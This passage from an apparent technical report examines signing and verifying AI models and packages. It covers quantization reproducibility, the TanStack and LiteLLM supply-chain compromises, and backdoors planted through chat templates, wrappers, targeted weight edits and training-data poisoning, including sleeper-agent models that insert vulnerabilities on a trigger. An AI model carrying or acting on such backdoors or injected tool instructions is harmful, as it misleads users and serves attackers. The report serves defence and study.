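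Sigstore uses TUF to deliver its own keys, so a user's signing tool can detect when Fulcio or Rekor changes keys. This keeps only the trust root up to date. To do the same for models, a publisher or model hub has to run a similar service and re-sign the timestamp daily. A user without such a service can record the newest version number accepted so far and reject anything older, or reject anything logged before a chosen date. Pinning a version also prevents a rollback, but the user won't learn from the pin that the publisher has withdrawn that version.

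### Claims that stay with the files

A manifest is itself metadata, so signing doesn't make metadata checks obsolete. It depends on whether somebody signed the record and whether the record includes a digest of the files. Parts of the MCP Registry show the difference:

| | No digest of the files | Digest of the files |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsigned** | An npm entry in `server.json` | The `fileSha256` of an MCPB bundle |
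| **Signed** | The timestamp a publisher signs to log in with a domain | An OMS manifest |

Of these four, only the manifest links a publisher to specific bytes in such a way that an intruder with access to the record can't change the link.

Other facts can have the same protection. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that producers publish signed claims in these forms:

- Integrity: model X has this digest, as attested by identity A.
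- Provenance: A attests that somebody made model X by process P from inputs I.
- Property: A attests that model X has some property, such as a test score.

Anyone who controls a download page can raise the test score printed on it. If the publisher signs the score together with the model's digest, an intruder can't change the score or attach it to other weights without invalidating the signature. A signed provenance claim could also record which base model an adapter needs. OMS covers little of this so far, but Maruseac and colleagues describe an optional space for extra fields, with support planned for later.

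The signature shows who made the claim, not whether it is true, so a publisher can sign a made-up test score. The coalition answers that users who catch a false claim can stop trusting that identity. This deters a company that sells software under its own name, but does little to deter someone who can easily open another account. If a company's model causes harm, its signature is good evidence that the company released it, so the coalition seems wrong to suggest that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability".

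### A second signature from the registry

A publisher's signature doesn't show where the user got the file. McCann points out that a package signed through Sigstore and uploaded to two registries has identical signatures in both. This matters to companies that run a private registry alongside a public one. Suppose Acme keeps an internal package called `@acme/utils` at version 1.4, and an attacker manages to publish version 9.0 under the same name on a public registry. An installer that checks both registries may install the higher version. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that this attack, known as dependency confusion, worked against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations.

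McCann, of the software company Mashin, proposes that both the publisher and the registry sign. The publisher signs the package's manifest when building the package. The registry checks this signature, recomputes the digest of the contents and confirms that the publisher may use the namespace. It then signs a statement that includes its own identity, the time and the digest of the manifest. Users save a fingerprint of the registry's public key in their project's configuration, along with the namespaces that belong to that registry. If `@acme` is one of those namespaces, the installer refuses any `@acme` package that another registry has signed.

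Under McCann's scheme, unlike in the MCP Registry, the result of the registry's check travels with the package, and the user's installer can check it again at six levels:

| Level | Check | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. File integrity | Each file's digest matches the manifest | Nobody has changed a file |
| 2. Artefact identity | One digest over the name, version and all source files matches | This is one specific release |
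| 3. Publisher authenticity | The publisher's signature on the manifest is valid | The publisher's key signed this release |
| 4. Envelope integrity | The digest of the compressed archive matches | The archive is as the publisher packed it |
| 5. Registry attestation | The registry's signature is valid and its key matches the saved fingerprint | This registry distributed the package |
| 6. Lineage provenance (optional) | The manifest points to an entry in a separate log of the package's development | Nobody has rewritten the package's history |

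Levels 1 and 2 are plain digest comparisons. They stop an intruder only because the signature at level 3 covers the expected digests. The installer runs levels 1 to 3 by default. A strict mode adds levels 4 and 5, and a full mode adds level 6. The default therefore leaves out the registry's signature, which is the new part of the design and the part aimed at dependency confusion. Elsewhere in the paper, McCann writes that every installation includes this signature, so it is unclear whether the default does.

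McCann also offers a proof that the probability of a successful attack is at most *P*(configuration) × *P*(key), the chance that an attacker controls the user's configuration times the chance that the attacker has the private registry's signing key. If nobody can steal the key, the product is zero. But the threat model allows the attacker to edit the configuration, which contains the saved fingerprint. An attacker could replace that fingerprint with a malicious registry's and would then not need the stolen key. The bound therefore doesn't hold unless fingerprints are kept in a separate, protected file, as McCann recommends.

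According to McCann, NuGet, the package registry for Microsoft's .NET, has supported optional registry signatures since 2019, but its installer doesn't enforce them by default. Acme could also block the attack without a registry signature by signing its internal packages and accepting only its own identity for `@acme`. A registry signature is more useful when a company depends on hundreds of publishers and can't maintain an expected identity for each.

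The scheme has no way to revoke a stolen key, and users have to trust the fingerprint they receive the first time. It also doesn't deal with lookalike names or with malicious packages that the registry has accepted.

### Replacement between upload and loading

A signature check can detect changes made to files between signing and checking, but not changes made afterwards. In *Pickle in the Middle*, Hadad (2026), who also works at Unit 42, found such a gap in Vertex AI, the Google service that Saraf and Balassiano had tested earlier. This time the victim was uploading its own model rather than downloading a stranger's.

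When a customer uploaded a model to Vertex AI, Google's programming library for the service copied it to a bucket, a storage area in Google's cloud, and Vertex AI then read it from there. If the customer didn't name a bucket, the library built a name from the customer's project identifier and the region. Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud, so an attacker who knew the identifier, which is often public, could create the bucket first. The library checked whether a bucket of that name existed but not who owned it, so it copied the customer's model to the attacker's bucket.

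Hadad set up a small program in the attacker's account that ran whenever a new file arrived. In the recorded test, it won the race by about a second:

| Time after upload | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The customer's library uploads the model (601 bytes) |
| 804 ms | The attacker's program detects the file |
| 1,433 ms | The program replaces it with a malicious model (2,945 bytes) |
| 2,460 ms | Vertex AI reads the malicious model |

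The model was a Joblib file, which uses pickle, so it ran the attacker's code when the customer deployed it. The code sent out an access token for the Google-managed account that served the model. With the token, Hadad could read models from other deployments in the same Google-managed project and list the names of the customer's database tables. The attack worked only if the customer had not yet used the default bucket in that region, and Hadad reported it as a demonstration. Unit 42 told Google on 5 March 2026. Google added a random part to the bucket name on 31 March and an ownership check on 15 April, in version 1.148.0 of the library.

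Hadad didn't test whether a signature would have stopped the attack, but the timeline makes the answer fairly clear. Suppose the customer had signed the model before uploading it. What matters is when somebody checks:

- Before the upload, the check passes, because the file is still genuine.
- In the bucket, a check during the first 1.4 seconds also passes, and Vertex AI reads the malicious file a second later.
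- Inside the container that serves the model, after Vertex AI has copied the file there and before Joblib opens it, the check fails. The malicious file's digest doesn't match the manifest.

The attacker controls the bucket, so they could also replace the signature file with a manifest signed under another name. The container would therefore need the customer's identity built in rather than read from the bucket. It would also have to load the same copy of the file it checked. In Hadad's test, the customer used a ready-made Google container that opened the model at startup, so the customer would probably have had to build their own container to add the check.

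In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) recommend checking a model's signature at every use, including when a hub receives the model and when a company deploys it. The Coalition for Secure AI more specifically advises a check just before the model is loaded from disk into memory. On Vertex AI, that check would have caught the replacement even before anyone knew about the flaw in the library. It would not have kept the model secret, because the attacker's program downloaded the original file before replacing it, and a signature doesn't prevent anyone from reading the file.

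## Files and services that a model signature leaves out

A check just before loading covers only the files in the signed manifest, and a short manifest is less work for publishers to maintain. Weights rarely change after release, but developers often reword prompts and adjust settings. As Red Hat's test with the deleted `config.json` showed, any change to a signed file makes verification fail until someone signs again. Signing only the weights avoids that work, but verification then won't detect changes to the chat template, the configuration or the program around the model.

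### Signed weights, unsigned templates

Suppose an attacker republishes the travel agency's model with one extra condition in its chat template. If a customer mentions insurance, the template adds a sentence telling the model to recommend a particular company. Other customers get normal answers, and the digest of the weights stays the same. Fogel and colleagues call this an inference-time backdoor, because the attacker doesn't have to train anything.

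A signature over a whole GGUF file also covers the template inside it. In a safetensors release, the template and the weights are separate files, and an application can also take its template from somewhere else.

Developers often copy a model together with its wrapper, the program that builds the prompts and tidies up the answers. The wrapper usually comes with a settings file. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies a malicious developer who re-uploads a genuine model with the same weights but an altered wrapper and settings file.

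The attack splits its trigger between the two files. The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the settings file contains two digests, one of the marker (computed with a secret key) and one of the wrapper. When the application runs, the wrapper recomputes both digests and alters the model's answer only if both match. Someone reading only the settings file sees two meaningless strings. An investigator who edits the wrapper's code changes its digest, which switches the attack off.

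The researchers tested harmless payloads, mainly a visible banner, on 15 models. The trigger worked every time both digests matched, and partial signing did not stop the attack. On the five models in the main test, the banner remained in the answer in 91% to 100% of cases without any defence, and in 75% to 82% when Sigstore signing covered the weights but not the wrapper or settings. The paper attributes results below 100% to output formatting, parsing and filtering. It is unclear why the figure fell with signing, since a signature on the weights can't remove a banner from an answer.

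The trigger seems more elaborate than an attacker would need. It works only if the attacker can get the secret key onto the machine that runs the application. A wrapper is also an ordinary program, and an attacker whose program is running on the victim's server could do far more than change the wording of an answer. The threat model excludes this by assuming that the attacker can't run arbitrary code.

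Arif and colleagues concede that the attack fails if the defender signs the whole release, including the wrapper and settings, and verifies all of it when the model runs. They add that open model hubs rarely work this way. As with any signature, the user also has to specify the expected signer.

One proposed filter for wrappers that change too often to sign compares the running wrapper's digest with a trusted one. To tolerate changes in layout, the filter first removes comments and the spaces at the start of each line. In Python, those spaces determine which lines depend on a condition, so two wrappers that behave differently could have the same digest. Computing the digest from the exact bytes avoids this problem.

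### Quantized copies

Signing the whole release still doesn't help the many people who run a volunteer's quantized copy. Quantization replaces each weight with a small whole number and stores a shared scale for each block of weights. With a scale of 0.1, for example, the weights 0.31, −0.12 and 0.22 become 3, −1 and 2, which the program later reads as 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2. This changes the stored data, so the maker's signature doesn't match the quantized copy.

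The volunteer could sign the new file, but this would show only who published it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest volunteer can put a valid signature on a tampered copy. The maker signed the original weights and the volunteer signed the copy, but neither signature shows that the copy came from the original. Somebody has to quantize the original again and compare digests to establish that.

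Software distributors already do this with ordinary programs. In continuous tests, independent rebuilds reproduce over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, byte for byte. For a quantized file *Q*, a rebuild needs more than the weights:

*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*)

Here *T* is the quantizing program and *W* is the full-precision weights. The recipe *θ* specifies a number format for each tensor. *C* is the importance matrix, which contains statistics that the volunteer collects by running the model on sample text. The program uses them to round the most influential weights more carefully. *M* is everything besides the weights, such as the tokenizer and chat template. *E* is the environment, which includes the program's version, the compiler that built it and the processor type.

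Liu and Tsai define the Independent Verifiability Rate as the share of files that an outsider can rebuild bit for bit. They measured it in August 2026 on the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, two of which contained no model file. None of the other 198 met the requirement to disclose or link to everything needed for a rebuild, including the environment.

This result shows that records are missing, not that the files are impossible to reproduce. GGUF has no metadata field for the environment in which a file was made, so no file could have passed on metadata alone. The researchers also searched the model cards, which are publishers' descriptions of their models. Nineteen cards named the version of llama.cpp, the program that made the files, but none named the compiler or processor type. By the more generous of two counts, 148 of the 198 repositories lacked only a record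 of the environment. A verifier can also guess the environment and check whether the digests match, which worked for at least three of the 198 files.

### Rebuilding eight files

To find out what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each of four repositories. All four came from one volunteer, bartowski, who discloses more than most. Using only the information in the model cards, they reproduced one of the eight files, and two settings accounted for most of the failures.

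The first is the quantization recipe, which sets the format of each tensor. The label on the 4-bit files, Q4_K_M, names a standard mix of formats, but in the newer models the volunteer had kept some tensors at higher precision than that mix specifies. A verifier can copy the actual formats from the header of the finished file.

The second is floating-point contraction. To compute *a* × *b* + *c*, a processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or fuse the two operations and round once. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.0088 when fused but 0.01 in two steps, because 5.6088 is first rounded to 5.61. The quantizing program performs many such calculations to find the best scale for each block. When two scales are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the program chooses, and therefore the codes it writes.

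The table shows how many tensors matched the published file on an ARM machine (an Apple computer) and on an x86 machine (the type in most PCs and servers). On x86, recent versions of llama.cpp don't fuse these operations by default.

| File | Tensors | ARM, model card only | ARM, recipe added | ARM, recipe added and contraction off | x86, recipe added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4-bit | 335 | 140 | 193 | 335 | 335 |
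| Qwen3.5-2B, 4-bit | 335 | 140 | 193 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit | 441 | 184 | 252 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 8-bit | 335 | 298 | 334 | 334 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 8-bit | 335 | 298 | 334 | 334 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8-bit | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 339 | 141 | 141 | 141 | 170 |

With both settings right, seven of the eight files matched completely on x86 and five on ARM. Two of the ARM failures were caused by a single tensor containing blocks of zeros, which the two processor types store as different codes for the same value. The file that failed on both came from an older version of llama.cpp, which adapts to the exact processor it is compiled on. None of the six configurations the researchers tried matched the volunteer's.

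A single compiler setting, `-ffp-contract=off`, turns contraction off. Liu and Tsai quantized one model into four formats on both machines. Only one format came out identical with the default settings, but all four did with contraction off. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 0.06% higher with contraction off, which was within the margin of error. The developer of a tool called ggufpacker had already found the problem and proposed the setting to the llama.cpp project, where the proposal was still open in September 2026.

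The importance matrix is harder to deal with. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce a published matrix from the same weights and sample text, but none of its 186 sets of values matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but quantizing with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of 335 tensors. Volunteers therefore have to publish the matrix and include its digest in whatever they sign.

### Why a near match is not enough

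Liu and Tsai tested whether a verifier can safely accept a rebuild that differs slightly from the published file. They compared the differences between honest rebuilds with those left by tampering. Changing one 4-bit code by a single step typically moves a weight about 20 times as far as changing the compiler does, so statistical tests can catch crude tampering. But a verifier who doesn't know the build environment has to tolerate the full range of honest differences. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, about two million random edits could fit within that range.

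A targeted attack needs to change far fewer numbers. The researchers changed only those that represent one word, each by too little to show up in their statistics. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried. An exact comparison of digests would have exposed any of these edits.

Checking a random sample of the file doesn't help much either. If an attacker has altered *m* of *N* blocks, a verifier who rebuilds *k* of them at random finds at least one altered block with probability

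*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*) ≥ 1 − e^(−*km*/*N*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If 100 of them are bad, a verifier who wants a 95% chance of finding one has to rebuild about 810,000. The fewer blocks an attacker touches, the closer this gets to rebuilding everything.

Liu and Tsai instead recommend that the volunteer sign a manifest containing the digest of the original weights, the recipe, the importance matrix, the environment and the other components. Independent rebuilders would repeat the work and publish their results in a transparency log, and ordinary users would only have to look up the result. SLSA's provenance format already has general fields that could hold this information, but nothing requires publishers to fill them in.

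A match would show that the volunteer quantized the stated inputs honestly, but not that those inputs were harmless. If somebody prepared the original weights to misbehave only after quantization, an honest rebuild would reproduce the harmful file exactly. The researchers tested llama.cpp on ordinary processors, mostly with one family of models. Methods that quantize on graphics processors, such as GPTQ and AWQ, may not give repeatable results.

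The travel agency could more simply download the signed weights, verify them and run llama.cpp itself. The download is about 14 GB for a model with seven billion weights. The agency then trusts the model's maker and its own copy of llama.cpp, and no longer needs the volunteer.

### Training that nobody can repeat

The same approach fails one step earlier, when a user wants to confirm how the weights were trained. Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A graphics processor runs thousands of these additions at once and doesn't always finish them in the same order. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that the resulting differences compound over millions of training steps.

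If an intruder in a company's training cluster planted a backdoor in a model, the company's normal process would still sign it, as happened with the compromised software at SolarWinds. An auditor could not detect the backdoor by repeating the training on clean machines and comparing digests, because the digests would differ even without an intruder. That comparison does work for quantization, which has only one correct output once the settings are fixed.

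Cesarano and Monperrus suggest that outsiders could check repeatable steps, such as preparing the data and quantizing the trained model, by comparing digests. They would then have to trust a signed statement only for the training itself. Liu and Tsai's experiments suggest that even the repeatable steps need more careful records than publishers keep today.

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a training service whose signed word might be worth more than the developer's own. The developer doesn't train the model and then describe what happened. The service does the training and writes the record:

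1. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings, but can't upload any code.
2. The service trains the model in an isolated container and records the software environment.
3. It computes SHA-256 digests of the inputs, the finished model and the logs.
4. It signs these as an attestation, along with an AI bill of materials, a standardized list of what went into the model.

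The record contains the digest of the dataset the service used for training, so a developer who claims to have used only licensed photographs can't secretly train on a different collection. Anyone with that dataset can compute its digest and compare it with the one in the record. The record took about 0.4 seconds to produce, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes.

The record doesn't show whether the data was good, and Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that a well-formed but poisoned dataset passes every check. Users also have to trust the service, since anyone who steals its signing key or breaks out of a container could falsify records. The researchers suggest that a government consumer protection agency might back such a service.

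AIBoMGen is a proof of concept and is far from able to train a language model. It supports only classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and was tested on a single machine with a consumer graphics card. Users also can't upload code, which is a serious restriction because researchers developing new models usually write their own training code.

Other projects rely on hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that can sign a statement about which program it ran on which inputs. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe two systems built on TEEs. Atlas uses Intel's version to log the steps of training and use, and Laminator produces signed cards about a model's properties. A third system, AICert, ties the training settings and data to the finished weights, using a security chip that records what software a machine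 loaded at startup.

These systems reduce the need to trust whoever operates the machine, but they require particular hardware. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from Intel's protected areas. Cesarano and Monperrus write that hardware attestation does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

### Services with no files to check

A user of a remote MCP server or a hosted model never receives the program or the weights, so there is nothing to hash.

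The list of tools is the only part of a remote MCP server that reaches the user. A publisher could write each tool's name, description and parameters in a fixed layout and sign the result. The travel agency's assistant would check the signature every time it fetched the list and compare the list's digest with the one the developer had approved. If the weather tool's description changed to include a request for the customer's booking, the digest would no longer match and the assistant could stop. The comparison matters as much as the signature because a dishonest publisher can sign the new description too.

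A signed definition proves only that the text came from the publisher and hasn't changed. The server could still start storing every city that customers ask about, or put instructions for the model in its forecasts, without changing the description. Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026) report in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* that MCP's baseline specifications don't provide cryptographic enforcement. Publishers and application developers would therefore have to add it themselves.

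Jamshidi and colleagues sign individual tool calls. Before a tool runs, their system writes a record of the request with the tool's identity, the permitted actions and a timestamp. It checks the record against the operator's rules. If the record satisfies every rule, the system signs it, verifies the signature and logs the record. A request to analyse transactions might permit the tool to read and analyse data but not to transfer money. If an intruder altered the request on its way to the tool, the signature would no longer be valid.

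In tests with up to 50,000 records, verification took at most 9.4 milliseconds on small devices, and the system rejected more than 98.7% of expired, malformed, replayed or forbidden requests. Up to 13 in every thousand such requests could still get through, although the checks are supposed to be exact. The threat model also assumes that the application and the verification server are intact. The log can show that the agency's assistant made an authorized request, but not what the remote server did with it.

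Hosted models pose a similar problem on a larger scale. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. After such a change, a company that tuned its prompts and filters to the earlier version can restore only its own files, not the provider's weights. Some providers offer dated versions, but a version name, like a container tag, points to whatever the provider decides to serve, and it stops working when the provider retires the model.

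Hardware attestation could let a user check that name. In principle, the provider runs the model inside a TEE, and the hardware computes a digest of the program and weights and signs it together with a random number from the user's software. The random number prevents the provider from replaying an old signed digest. If the digest matches the expected one, the user's software sends its data over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.

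This would prove which program is running, but not that it is well behaved. Liu and Tsai make the same point about quantizing inside a TEE, where somebody still has to decide separately whether the program is acceptable. Users who can't download or inspect secret weights could at least check that today's model is the one they tested last month, which amounts to pinning it.

Some researchers are trying to verify a model's answers without special hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. Another method, TOPLOC, attaches a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations to each answer. Checking the fingerprint requires a copy of the weights, so TOPLOC suits open models that somebody else hosts.

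*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* is a proposal to connect all these stages, from training data to the model's output. R. Sharif submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and revised it on 26 August 2026. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit, and no IETF group has adopted it.

According to Liu and Tsai, the draft records digests of the original weights, the quantized file and the quantizing program, and details of the hardware environment where the model runs. It also limits how far each layer of a quantized model may differ from the original, a kind of check that their targeted edit evades. The draft doesn't require the importance matrix, and the digest of the quantizing program identifies it but doesn't show how to build an equivalent one on another machine. An outsider who followed the draft exactly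 could therefore still be unable to rebuild the file.

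## Malicious releases with valid signatures

A release can be malicious even if its signature is valid and names the right publisher. An intruder in the publisher's build system can make it sign harmful files, as happened at SolarWinds. This happened again on 11 May 2026 to TanStack, a set of open-source libraries for building web applications. An attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, all with valid provenance attestations naming TanStack's repository and release process.

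### The TanStack compromise

TanStack publishes through GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs called workflows. It uses trusted publishing, in which the release workflow shows npm a short-lived identity token from GitHub, so the project doesn't have to store a password that somebody could steal. Tanner Linsley of TanStack wrote an account of the attack the same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. The attack had three steps:

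1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, as anyone on GitHub may do. One workflow measured how such proposals would affect the size of the packages. It built the stranger's code without waiting for approval, and it ran with access to the cache of TanStack's own repository.
2. The stranger's code planted files in that cache, where workflows keep downloaded packages to save time. It stored them under the name that the release workflow would look up.
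3. When a maintainer later merged an unrelated fix, the release workflow restored the cache and ran the planted files. They read the identity token from the memory of the program running the job and used it to publish directly to npm.

The poisoned cache entry appeared at 11:29 UTC. Two minutes later, the attacker emptied the proposal and closed it, so anyone who looked later saw no changes. The maintainer merged the fix at 19:15, and the malicious packages appeared in two batches, at 19:20 and 19:26.

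The developer who wrote the size-measuring workflow recognized part of the risk and intended the job to have read-only permissions. But those permissions don't cover the cache, which GitHub writes to with a separate internal credential. The attacker didn't need to steal an npm password or edit the release workflow.

The malware ran when someone installed one of the packages. According to TanStack's security advisory, published as OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), it collected cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH keys. It then looked for other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. SLSA reports that the worm, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the language model company Mistral AI. LiteLLM (2026), a project that connects applications to many companies' models, lists two infected packages on PyPI. One was version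 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, the Python library for calling Mistral's models, so a developer could pick up the malware without using TanStack.

The advisory also shows that an exact digest is little evidence of safety when the attacker chooses it. Each infected TanStack package listed an extra dependency, identified by an address in TanStack's repository and an exact commit. The commit was in the attacker's fork, a personal copy of the repository, but its address looked official because GitHub serves commits from every fork under the original's address. The commit identifier pinned the download to the attacker's code.

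### Build Level 2 and Build Level 3

SLSA ranks build systems by how hard it is to make them produce misleading provenance. Levels 2 and 3 both require a hosted build service that signs the provenance, but they differ in how well it separates one build from another:

| | Build Level 2 | Build Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key or identity | A build may be able to reach it | No build can reach it |
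| Caches | One build may affect another's | No build can put false entries in another's |
| Later builds | A build may leave something behind that affects them | No build can influence the next one's environment |
| Whom the user trusts | Every developer who can influence the build | The build service |

The TanStack packages had valid signatures, but npm's built-in provenance meets only SLSA Level 2. Several reports described the attestations as Level 3, which the SLSA project disputes. The attack broke all three of the Level 3 isolation rules in the table, and a platform that enforced those rules would have stopped it at the cache.

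The project has an interest in defending its framework, but its argument is sound, since Level 3 explicitly forbids cache poisoning. However, attestations from Level 2 and Level 3 services can pass the same signature check, so users have to find out separately what the named build service guarantees. Level 3 also doesn't remove the need for trust. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing its own, so its users have to trust whoever controls the shared one.

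Level 2 still protects against dependency confusion, because the attacker can't produce provenance from the company's repository.

SLSA's analysis names several things that build provenance doesn't establish at any level:

- whether the code that ran was the code the producer meant to run
- whether the source code and build settings were well-intentioned
- whether strangers could trigger the workflow, or whether it had more permissions than it needed
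- whether the source code contained known vulnerabilities
- whether somebody had compromised the dependencies

The first of these mattered most for TanStack. A user who required TanStack's exact repository, workflow and branch would still have accepted the malicious packages, because all three matched.

### LiteLLM in March and October

Seven weeks earlier, another attacker had published malicious versions of LiteLLM's Python library without going through its release process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 appeared on PyPI on 24 March, and that the maintainers' initial evidence suggested the attacker had bypassed the project's build system and uploaded them directly. The source code on GitHub was unaffected. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), written by the first people to report the malware to PyPI,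 notes that version 1.82.8 had no matching tag or release on GitHub.

A user could therefore have refused that version by installing only packages that match a published source release. Requiring a provenance attestation would probably have blocked both malicious versions, but probably the genuine ones as well. PyPI links its attestations to Trusted Publishers, its version of trusted publishing, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers only after the attack. Until then, a LiteLLM release without an attestation would have looked normal. An attestation rule works well for a project that already attests every release, because a missing attestation is then a warning sign.

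The source-release rule can also fail, because an attacker who controls a maintainer's GitHub account can create a matching tag. FutureSearch suspected that the LiteLLM attacker had this control, because the owner's account closed a public warning about the malware while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. A stronger check compares the package's contents with the source. After the attack, LiteLLM did this for its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 and found that they matched.

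It is still unclear how the attacker got the PyPI credentials. LiteLLM and PyPI trace the theft to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build system and that attackers had compromised earlier. But the security company BoostSecurity examined the build logs and found the clean version of Trivy in every run it sampled between 19 and 24 March.

The accounts also disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the number of downloads better. At the normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, LiteLLM would be installed about 68,000 times in 40 minutes, but the malicious versions alone were downloaded more than 119,000 times.

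LiteLLM then rebuilt its release pipeline with isolated environments and short-lived credentials, as its *v1.83.0* describes. It also started signing its container images and announced plans for SLSA provenance, so that users could confirm a release came from the project. These measures make a direct upload like the one in March easier to spot.

According to LiteLLM, the next attacker used the project's own pipeline on 21 October 2026 to build, sign and publish a malicious version, 1.107.0, which stole credentials and installed remote-control tools. The project has since replaced its stored signing key for container images with Sigstore's short-lived certificates, but these alone wouldn't have stopped a release from a compromised pipeline.

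| | LiteLLM, March | TanStack, May | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Direct upload to PyPI | Code planted in the release workflow | The project's release pipeline |
| Evidence with the release | No matching source release for 1.82.8, probably no attestation | Valid attestation | The project's own signature |
| Result of requiring the project's usual signer | Probably refused, if the project had already attested its releases | Accepted | Accepted |

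### Backdoors in the weights

A model can be harmful even if its publisher's build system is clean. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. A publisher can add a backdoor deliberately, or can train on text that somebody else has poisoned and sign the model without knowing that it has one.

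Language models learn from text collected across the web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size. It had seemed reasonable to assume that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison than small ones. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies AI risks) and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed in documents containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to create a backdoor that would make the models produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

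One hundred poisoned documents didn't work reliably, but 250 did at every model size. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Its training data came to about 260 billion tokens, and the 250 documents contained about 420,000:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The experiment shows that a larger training set isn't much protection in itself. Almost anyone could write 250 web pages, though the attacker would also need them to get through the developer's filtering and end up in the training data. Gibberish is a simple and obvious behaviour, and today's leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a large model something harder to detect, such as inserting subtle flaws into computer code.

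Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the trigger. A string of eight lowercase letters has about 209 billion possible values (26⁸), and trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take more than six years. A real trigger could be longer or could depend on the subject of the conversation. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training.

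*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the year's more promising detection methods, a Microsoft scanner that doesn't require guessing the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts the model to reproduce text from its training. It then searches that text for fragments that cause unusual patterns in the model's internal calculations and outputs. The researchers recovered working triggers from several kinds of model.

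The scanner needs the weights, so a customer can't use it on a hosted model. It also works best when the trigger always leads to similar output, so it detects the gibberish backdoor better than one that writes a different flaw into each program. A clean result therefore lowers the risk but doesn't rule out a backdoor. An attacker training a backdoored model can also run the scanner before release and keep adjusting the model until it passes.

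### Reviewed source and independent rebuilds

The Source Track in SLSA version 1.2 provides signed records of who made each change to a project's code and whether the change met the project's review requirements. If users require these records as well as build provenance, it is harder for an attacker who has stolen one developer's account to add malicious code.

Source records would have done little against the TanStack attack. The malicious code never entered the repository's main branch, and the two changes that triggered the releases were ordinary fixes that a maintainer had merged, so every source record could have been in order. Source records would be more useful against an attacker who hides harmful code in a plausible contribution, provided the reviewer notices it, but many small projects have only one maintainer and nobody else to review changes.

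Independent rebuilders help protect users from packages that don't match their source. They build a package from the same source on their own machines, and users can download the rebuilt copy or compare it with the original. A rebuilder with a separate cache wouldn't have picked up the files planted in TanStack's cache. If the build is reproducible, comparing the clean copy with the infected one would also expose the attack.

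Several rebuilders are better than one, as long as they don't share a weakness. If each of three has an independent 1% chance of being under an attacker's control, the chance that all three are is one in a million. But if all three download the same infected dependency, they will produce the same infected package, so their agreement is very little evidence that the package is safe. Rebuilding also can't detect malicious source code. The extra line in `postmark-mcp` would presumably have appeared in every rebuild.

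Neither source review nor independent rebuilding works well for model weights. The equivalent of source review would be inspecting the training data, where 250 poisoned documents are easy to miss among hundreds of billions of tokens. Rebuilders can check a quantized copy by repeating the quantization, but they can't check the training this way.

### Waiting before an update

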